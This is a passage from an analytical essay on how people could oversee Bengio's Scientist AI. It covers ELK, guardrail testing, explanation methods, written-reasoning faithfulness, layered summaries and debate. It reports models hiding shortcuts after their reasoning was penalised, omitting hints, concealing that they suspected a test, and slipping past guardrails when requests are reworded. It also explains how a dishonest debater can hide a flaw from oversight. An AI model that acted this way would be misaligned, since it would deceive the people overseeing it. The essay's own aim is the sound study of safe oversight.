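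Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggests turning questions about uncertain events into questions with definite answers. For example, the data may leave it uncertain whether a release will cause harm, but the statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, because the data and the prior determine that probability, even if the calculation is too long for anyone to do. A system with enough computing power could learn to judge such statements correctly.

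The guardrail would need a safety margin. Suppose people will accept a release only if the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent, and the network's estimates are always within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior. An estimate of 0.5 per cent is then low enough, but 0.8 per cent is not, because the posterior could be as high as 1.2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, so nobody knows yet how large the margin should be.

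Their definition of overconfidence allows a similar gap. At one setting, an answer counts as overconfident if the network's estimate of the chance of harm is below 1 per cent when the posterior probability is above 2 per cent. Their proof that such answers become rare covers the questions people actually ask, so a network could remain overconfident about unusual ones. If one answer in a million were overconfident, ten million answers would include about ten overconfident ones, all of which could be about harm.

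### Facts and beliefs

So far, we have assumed that the system tries to answer the question people ask. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a reason to doubt this, which they called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, suppose a hospital monitor measures the level of a drug in a patient's blood. One AI system learns to report the actual level, while another learns to report what a doctor looking at the monitor would believe. As long as the monitor works, the two systems give the same answers. If it breaks and shows a normal reading when the level is dangerous, the first system reports the danger and the second reports that the level is normal.

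Training on human judgements does not reliably produce the first system. People label examples according to their beliefs, so both systems get full marks whenever those beliefs are right. If the monitor had broken during training without anyone noticing, the label would be wrong, and the system that reports people's beliefs would score higher. Asking more test questions does not help, because people can mark only the answers they can check, and the two systems agree on those.

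Consistency checks do not distinguish the truth from what a sensible person would believe, since both are consistent. Some researchers have looked for latent knowledge inside a network by using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, a method that *Beyond Calibration* (2026) mentions in its review of consistency tests. A careful doctor's beliefs would satisfy that rule even if some of them were false.

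LawZero's reply starts from training data that separate facts from claims, so that people can ask Scientist AI whether a statement is true instead of what someone would say about it. Outside science and mathematics, however, the data contain many claims and few confirmed facts, so the system might never learn what it means to mark a statement as fact. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever the data record that somebody claimed X. The Predictor then has to estimate whether X is true to explain why people said it.

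They expect this to give factual statements their ordinary meaning, because facts usually explain the data more simply than beliefs do. If a compound is poisonous, that single fact helps to explain laboratory measurements, warnings in several languages and the reports of doctors who have never met. A theory that mentions only what people believe has to account for each of these separately, which makes it longer, and the prior favours shorter explanations.

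This argument is good when there are independent measurements. In the hospital example, laboratory blood tests would disagree with the broken monitor, and the real drug level would explain the disagreement better than the doctor's belief would. The argument is weaker when nearly all the evidence is what people say. If everyone is wrong about a question and nothing in the data contradicts them, even the exact posterior may be wrong in the same way.

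Bengio argues that the system's confident answers can be trusted even if it withholds some knowledge. He treats the system as a classifier that labels each statement true, false or unknown. With enough data and computing power, the worst it would do is label a statement "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. A cautious guardrail would treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. This works only if the words in the question keep their meaning. If "the patient is safe" had come to mean "a doctor would call the patient safe", a confident answer could be correct in that sense and still mislead the person who asked.

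Bengio said this kind of drift in meaning might be the hardest part of the project, and that he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the system interprets statements as an ordinary language model would. This test could catch unusual meanings, but it is less suited to the ELK problem, because ordinary language models learned from human writing and may also fail to distinguish what is true from what people say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ELK "is not fully resolved".

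*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, does not discuss ELK, but its argument about causation bears on this reply. It argues that a system cannot work out what causes what from conditional probabilities alone, without either acting on the world or assuming something about causes. If so, the system may be unable to tell from the data whether people made a claim because it was true or for some other reason. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The second assumption is a poor defence against the ELK problem because a system that adopts it would trust human beliefs. LawZero's design does include causal assumptions and trains the Predictor on questions about interventions, but those questions come from the system's own causal models,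 so they do not replace experiments.

The post's other objection is that a system trained on human data could learn to play a malicious character, as a language model can. LawZero replies that its data present human writing as something to explain, not imitate. That removes one reason for the system to imitate people, but any system that predicts what people will say needs a good model of their beliefs. The system could still use that model to answer as a person would, and the factual form of the question has to prevent this.

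### Questions nobody asked

Query tests also depend on which questions the overseer asks. If a system that answers a million questions a day made no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen ones, the rule of three would still allow for about 1,000 wrong answers a day. That bound holds only if later questions resemble the sample. The same difficulty arises in training Scientist AI, because people have to identify the questions about harm that Requirement 5.17 covers.

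An overseer may need to ask the same question more than once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into sets of four close variants and gave each prompt repeatedly. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent on this measure, although every model shown in the main comparison could solve at least 98.5 per cent of the sets if one success was enough.

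These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions, because the researchers built the sets from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, whereas most questions about a theory would be in words. A guardrail still has to answer correctly every time, not just once, because a user can keep rewording a dangerous request. If each new wording has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting past the guardrail, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. An overseer should therefore ask important questions in many forms and judge the system by its worst answer.

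In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so researchers can measure how likely a bad reply is even when the model never gives it. They measure this for many queries, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a billion among 100 queries, one in ten million among 1,000 and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continued, a million queries would include one with about a 10 per cent chance of producing the bad reply. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

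An overseer could adapt this method to a guardrail by asking about many plans that experts know to be harmful and recording how far each estimate of harm is above the threshold. If the smallest distance shrinks steadily as the number of plans grows, the overseer can use the trend to estimate how many more plans it would take before one got through. The forecast assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions and that nothing changes abruptly. It would miss a fault that appears only when a question contains one particular phrase, and in general no set of queries from outside a system can rule out every hidden behaviour. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so taking test questions from ordinary use is safer than writing special ones that a system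 might recognise.

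## Does an explanation of one prediction show how the theory works?

Testing can show that a system's answer is wrong without showing what produced it. An overseer can also ask for a local explanation, an account of why the system gave one answer. The explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. It can be short even if the theory is enormous, but it covers only that answer.

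A local explanation can be a derivation, which lists the statements behind an answer and shows how they combine. Suppose that, under a theory, the steady level of a drug in the blood equals the infusion rate divided by the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. If a patient receives 100 mg an hour and has a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the predicted level is 20 mg per litre. The derivation consists of the rule and the patient's infusion rate and clearance. A pharmacologist can check the rule and apply it to other patients.

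A local explanation can also be a simplified model that approximates the system's answers around one case. For this patient, the model might be that each extra litre of clearance lowers the level by about 4 mg per litre. That is accurate for cases close to this one, but the theory contains no such statement.

Derivations are more informative, but they leave out whatever the answer did not need. If the theory also states that a second drug halves clearance, the derivation for a patient who does not take that drug will not mention this effect. A system can supply a faithful derivation only if it derived the answer from statements. When a neural network answers directly, people have to approximate it with a simplified model or rely on what it writes about its own reasoning.

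### LIME and SHAP

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, a method for fitting simplified models, in 2016. It makes many altered copies of a case, asks the system about each one, and fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. For our patient, if the copies stay very close, LIME produces roughly

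level ≈ 20 + 0.2 × (infusion rate − 100) − 4 × (clearance − 5)

At an infusion rate of 100 mg an hour, the formula compares with the theory as follows:

| Clearance (litres an hour) | Level according to the theory | Level according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 18.2 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 22.2 | 22 |
| 2 | 50 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 | 36 |

The formula is nearly exact for similar patients but badly wrong for one whose kidneys are failing. If the safe limit were 50, someone who relied on the formula would approve an infusion that takes this patient to twice the limit. The coefficients don't show where the formula stops working.

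SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides an answer among the inputs. It uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP compares the patient with a baseline. Suppose the baseline patient receives 50 mg an hour and has a clearance of 10, which gives a level of 5. Our patient's level is 15 higher. If we change the infusion rate first, the level rises by 5, and changing the clearance then adds 10. In the opposite order, the clearance adds 5 and the infusion rate adds 10. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each input a score of 7.5. In practice, it usually averages over many baseline patients as well.

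The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline patient also received 100 mg an hour, the infusion rate would score zero and the clearance would score 10. A reader might conclude that the infusion rate does not matter, although doubling it would double the level.

### Methods that disagree

LIME gives our patient's clearance a negative number, because more clearance would lower the level. SHAP gives it a positive number, because the patient's clearance is lower than the baseline, which raises the level. Both numbers are correct and measure different things, but people often read both as measures of how important an input is.

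For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

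The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more when there were more inputs, and they seemed to disagree more when the model was more complex. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored whole regions, but two other methods that scored single pixels gave almost uncorrelated results. When the researchers asked practitioners how they settled disagreements, 86 per cent of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that they had no rule.

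*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### What the scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of these methods can be no better than guessing. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the answer and the baseline average. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. The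 theorems do not cover LIME.

The proof rests on a construction. Take any score for an input and any behaviour of the model near the case. Some model has both, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted until the score comes out right. So one model in which risk rises with the dose and another in which it falls can give the dose exactly the same score. A person who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. For any rule that uses the score to decide whether an effect is present,

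sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that is there, and specificity is the chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The input must vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to join the behaviours being compared to straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. SHAP works well for linear models, which do not meet it.

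This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and moved one input at a time through 20 nearby values to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the input affected the output at nearby values. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

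Their remedy is to query the model many times about the change that matters. For our patient, that means asking directly for the level at a clearance of 1. This works well for one or two inputs, but trying every combination of ten values for each of ten inputs would take ten billion queries.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together. These results favour explanations built from mechanisms, because a statement such as "the level is the infusion rate divided by the clearance" groups the inputs that act together.

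### One case or every case

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) found that whether one answer is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the model and on what counts as an explanation. The paper defines a local sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values determine the answer for one case, whatever values the other inputs take. For example, a high dose and failing kidneys might be enough for a system to predict danger, regardless of the patient's age. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values determine the answer for every possible patient.

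In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff, finding the smallest local set is easy. A program can start with the inputs that contribute most and stop when the rest can no longer change the result. Finding a global set is much harder, because the program has to rule out every combination of values in which an input outside the set would change the result.

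The order reverses for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A program can find the smallest global set quickly, but finding the smallest local set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Neural networks are also harder to explain locally than globally in this sense, partly because a single case can have an enormous number of minimal explanations, while the model has only one minimal global set.

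These results do not make a large theory easy to understand as a whole. A global sufficient reason lists which inputs ever matter, but not how they matter, and for a theory of medicine the list would include nearly every input. The number of local explanations is more important for an overseer, because a reader who sees one valid explanation may be seeing one of thousands, and which one they see depends on the method that produced it.

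### Written reasoning

Language models can also explain themselves in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easier to read than a list of scores, but they may omit what drove the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

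Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

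In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

More capable models may also need to write less down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Written reasoning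 is still worth reading, because an admission of a shortcut gives people something to investigate. But reasoning that looks clean is not strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Reading the network directly

If a model leaves something out of its written reasoning, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to break models down into understandable components and describe how these components produce behaviour. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team in 2025, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

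Translating activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The second copy can rebuild it more accurately when the description contains more useful information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

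The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the two copies could in principle come to use some words in ways people would misread. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. For Scientist AI, they could be used to check whether the network's quick answers depend on something the Explainer never mentions.

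### What LawZero expects of the Explainer

LawZero expects the Explainer's statements to be more faithful than ordinary written reasoning, because the system calculates the answer from them and because training rewards consistency. In the earlier example of a patient whose kidneys may clear a drug slowly, changing any of the three probabilities would normally change the answer from 0.22.

Despite these advantages, a statement may not matter to the answer. The Predictor might put the chance of an unsafe level at 0.22 whether or not the kidneys are slow. The calculation would still give 0.22, but the statement about the kidneys would have no effect on it. An overseer can detect this by comparing the two conditional probabilities. In the original example they were 0.7 and 0.1, so the statement mattered a great deal.

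Consistency creates a less obvious difficulty. The Explainer could have proposed a different statement, such as "the patient takes a medicine that slows the drug's removal". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.1, and puts the chance of an unsafe level at 0.85 if it is true and 0.15 if it is false. Then

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.22

A perfectly consistent Predictor reaches the same answer through any set of statements. The arithmetic is therefore correct in both explanations, but they point a doctor to different causes. The Explainer chooses which one the doctor sees, and it might repeatedly choose harmless-looking statements over ones that would raise concern. Since the system can propose several sets of statements for one query, an overseer should ask to see all of them and ask about causes that none of them mentions.

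Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. Its statements are useful as explanations only if they have their ordinary meanings and the Predictor's answers really depend on those meanings. Both conditions still need testing on an actual system. Google's result also suggests that developers should be cautious about rewarding the Explainer for statements that reviewers like, or penalising it for alarming ones, because its explanations might then look better but reveal less.

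### From many explanations to one theory

An overseer might hope to combine many local explanations into an account of the whole theory. Bassan and colleagues show how to do this for sufficient reasons. The overseer lists, for each case, every set of inputs whose values could be changed to alter the answer. A global sufficient reason must include at least one input from each set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest global sufficient reason. If changing the dose alone would alter one patient's answer, and changing a gene alone would alter another's, a global sufficient reason must include both.

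The method requires the sets for all possible cases, and 20 yes-or-no inputs produce more than a million cases. If the gene matters only in patients with kidney disease and nobody asks about such a patient, the combined account will leave the gene out, even if every explanation in it is faithful.

Explanations can also conflict. Near a clearance of 5, LIME estimates that an extra litre an hour lowers our patient's drug level by about 4. Near a clearance of 1, it estimates a slope of about −100. Both explanations are faithful, and comparing them shows that the relationship is curved, which neither shows alone. So when simplified models of two cases conflict, the conflict may be informative and need not indicate a fault.

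A conflict between derivations is more serious. Suppose the system predicts a high level of one drug because it puts the probability that a patient's kidneys work slowly at 0.8. It then recommends a full dose of another drug because it puts the probability that the same patient's kidneys work normally at 0.7. Each explanation may accurately report what produced its answer, and a doctor who read only one would have no reason to object. But the two probabilities add up to 1.5, and they cannot add up to more than 1 if both answers use the same information about the patient.

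Scientist AI is supposed to average over competing theories, so its explanations can use rival assumptions without being mistaken. One explanation may describe what follows if the kidneys are slow, and another what follows if they are normal. The overseer has to check whether the system gives an assumption the same probability wherever it appears in the same context.

People cannot make these comparisons by reading alone, because ten thousand explanations form about 50 million pairs. A program can reduce the work by grouping explanations that mention the same quantity, but it has to recognise that "slow clearance" and "poor elimination" may mean the same thing. Comparing pairs also misses some contradictions. Suppose one explanation assumes that enzyme A or enzyme B breaks down a drug, another assumes that enzyme A does not, and a third assumes that enzyme B does not. Any two of these assumptions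 can be true together, but all three cannot.

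## Can layered summaries lead a reader to the faulty part?

An overseer cannot compare thousands of explanations one by one, but could start from a summary of the whole theory and open only the parts that look wrong. To build a layered summary of a theory with 1,000,000 statements, a program sorts the statements into groups of ten and writes a short summary of each group, which gives 100,000 summaries. It then summarises those in groups of ten, and repeats this until a single summary is left at the top, after six rounds in total.

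The reader opens the top summary to see the ten summaries beneath it, then opens one of those, and so on. After six openings, the reader has read about 60 items and reached ten statements of the theory itself. At 100 items a day, this takes less than a day.

However, the reader has to pick the right item every time. A reader who picked at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the group that contains a given fault. Reading 60 random statements instead of using the summaries would give a better chance, 6 in 100,000.

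### How faults get lost

A reader can follow a fault down from the top only if the summaries preserve some sign of it. Suppose each round of summarising preserves the sign with probability 0.95. The chance that it survives all six rounds is

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of such faults leave no trace in the top summary. If the probability is 0.8 per round, only 26 per cent survive. The reader also has to recognise the sign. A reader who picks the right item nine times out of ten has a 53 per cent chance of doing so six times in a row. The chance that the sign survives and the reader follows it to the bottom is then about 39 per cent.

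A cautious reader could open the two most suspicious items each time instead of one. This means reading 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 630 items, or about six days' work. If the right item is among the two 99 per cent of the time, the reader reaches the fault 94 per cent of the time, provided the summaries still contain a sign of it.

To preserve more signs of faults, the program could build several layered summaries of the same theory, each with different groups. If three summaries lost signs independently, about 98 per cent of faults would still show in at least one. The losses would probably not be independent, because a model that leaves a detail out of one summary as unimportant is likely to leave it out of the others.

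How the text is grouped also matters. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two systems that build summaries in layers. RAPTOR groups passages with similar content, while GraphRAG maps the links between people, places and things in the documents and summarises each closely linked cluster. Grouping by links looks more suitable for a theory, because two contradictory statements about the same enzyme would probably be in the same group, where the summariser could detect the conflict.

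### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) tested layered summaries on novels. The OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The people giving feedback compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

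For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Ratings for whole books were much lower than ratings for any single step. People who checked a single step could not see the errors carried over from earlier steps.

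Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model's summary described a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. A summary of ten statements about an enzyme could contain the same kind of error if the meaning of "threshold" depended on a statement in another group.

Other information disappeared because it was spread too thinly. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A theory's equivalent would be a slight bias, such as 10,000 estimates of harm that are each a little too low. A layered summary could lose that pattern in the first round, even if every summary was a reasonable account of its ten statements.

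The layers did make it easier to check what a summary contained. A reader could trace an isolated fact down to the original passage, but only if the summary included it.

### False statements and missing exceptions

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured how often book summaries contain false claims. They hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, and asked them to check 3,158 claims from layered summaries of 26 books. The share of faithful claims ranged from about 70 per cent for the weakest model to about 90 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. About half of the unfaithful claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. The best automatic checker read the entire book for each claim but was still unreliable at finding unfaithful ones. Readers also complained that the summaries left out important events, and even the strongest models gave too much space to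 the ends of books.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, report that repeatedly merging summaries can make a model's invented claims more common. They got better results on legal documents and stories by giving the model relevant passages from the original at each merge. For a theory, the program could attach the most important original statements to every summary, though this would give the reader more to read.

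Newer models have not closed the gap with people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters scored human summaries above those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones. This is a problem for an overseer, because a summary that reads smoothly gives no reason to check the more detailed text beneath it.

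Missing exceptions are probably a bigger danger than false claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models stated conclusions more broadly than the originals did, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. "The drug is safe at 400 mg, except in patients with kidney disease" may become "the drug is safe at 400 mg" after one round of summarising and "the drug is safe" after two.

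A high faithfulness score does not rule this out. Under the rating guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details. Links to the source do not solve the problem either. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes a model that linked a claim to a relevant passage that only partly supported it. A reader could catch that error by following the link, but would have to suspect it first.

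A summariser may also rely on what it remembers about a subject instead of the text it is given. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full text usually gave better results, but for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory often scored higher. If a theory of malaria differed from the textbooks in one place, a summariser that relied on memory might describe the textbook version and hide the statement that most needed checking.

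There is some evidence that summaries lose less than these results suggest. AI agents that work for hours regularly replace their notes with a summary when they run out of room. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, for two models with very large memories, how early they did this made no meaningful difference to their results. Keeping a full copy of the notes on disk did not consistently help. But an agent is given its task and can keep whatever the task requires, whereas the writer of a layered summary does not know which statement is faulty. This matters because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, if two different histories have the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one took place. Likewise, if a sound theory and a faulty one have the same summary, a reader cannot tell from it which theory it describes.

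### When is a summary correct?

A summary can sound plausible and still give wrong answers about what would happen if somebody changed something. Research on causal abstraction offers a stricter test. Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), define when a simple causal model is a correct summary of a detailed one. The test uses interventions, which force some quantities to take chosen values, as a medical treatment might. You can intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then make the corresponding intervention in the simple model. The two routes must give the same answer:

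τ(detailed model after i) = simple model after ω(i)

Here, i is an intervention, τ translates detailed results into the terms of the summary, and ω does the same for interventions. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have used the same idea to test whether a neural network works as a simpler causal model describes.

Suppose enzymes A and B clear a drug from the blood at rates of a and b litres an hour, and a patient receives 100 mg an hour. In the detailed theory, the steady drug level is 100 / (a + b), and a share b / (a + b) of the drug passes through B, which turns it into a toxic product. At first, a is 3 and b is 2. The summary replaces the two rates with the total clearance, c. In the summary, the level is 100 / c and 40 per cent of the drug passes through B.

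| Rates of A and B | Total clearance | Level, theory | Level, summary | Share through B, theory | Share through B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 (no treatment) | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 40% |

The summary passes the test for the drug level, because the two routes agree whatever values a treatment gives to a and b. It fails for the toxic product, and no rule based on total clearance could fix this, because the first and last rows have the same total but different shares. A doctor who relied on the summary would miss a doubling of the toxic product.

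The summary would be correct if no treatment changed the ratio between the two enzymes. Beckers and Halpern allow for this by restricting the interventions that a summary has to cover, and they call an abstraction "strong" if it covers every intervention in the simple model. A useful summary of a theory would therefore state which changes it covers. Some changes have no counterpart in the summary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows this with an intervention on only one of two variables that have been combined. If a treatment sets a to 1 and leaves b alone, the total clearance depends on the patient's b, which the summary leaves out.

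Few practical summaries would pass perfectly. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures a summary's error as its largest disagreement with the detailed model across the interventions considered. For the share through B, the largest disagreement in the table is 40 percentage points. A safety case needs this worst-case figure rather than the average, which would be lower.

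A program could run this test on the lowest layer of summaries if the theory and the summaries were precise enough. Ten yes-or-no quantities, each left alone, forced to "yes" or forced to "no", give 3^10 = 59,049 interventions to try. If every layer passed the test against the layer below, for matching sets of interventions, the top summary would agree with the theory. Summaries in ordinary language don't define their quantities precisely enough, so someone would first have to translate them into a causal model.

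Even a perfect score would not guarantee that a reader could find a fault. Suppose the true rates are 3 and 2 but the theory gives them as 4 and 1. The total is still 5, so a summary of the drug level is correct and doesn't reveal either error. The errors are harmless to a reader who cares only about the drug level, but they matter to someone who asks about the toxic product.

### Letting an opponent choose the path

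An overseer could have a second AI system look for the fault instead of relying on a reader to notice signs of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. For a layered summary, one system, Alice, would defend the top summary. The other, Bob, which can read the whole theory beforehand, would pick the weakest of the ten items beneath it, and Alice would then defend that item. After six picks, each one layer further down, the judge would have to assess only a single statement.

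Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many there are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 41,538 for the first half, she has to claim 36,961 for the second half, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice must divide it again. After about 20 divisions, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

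Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true and both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to problems in PSPACE, a huge class that includes problems whose full solution would take an exponential number of steps to write out. In a small experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a simple program. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when it saw six pixels.

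### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that debaters often don't know where the error is. In debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

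Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but not which, and dividing the ranges further does not help him find out. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones.

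They describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the sub-claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument.

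Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that it can fail only if many steps are wrong. The limits of random sampling therefore apply here too, because sampling works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss a single fatal one.

### Prover and estimator

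*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from there, and human judgement settles the last step. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and larger errors are worth more.

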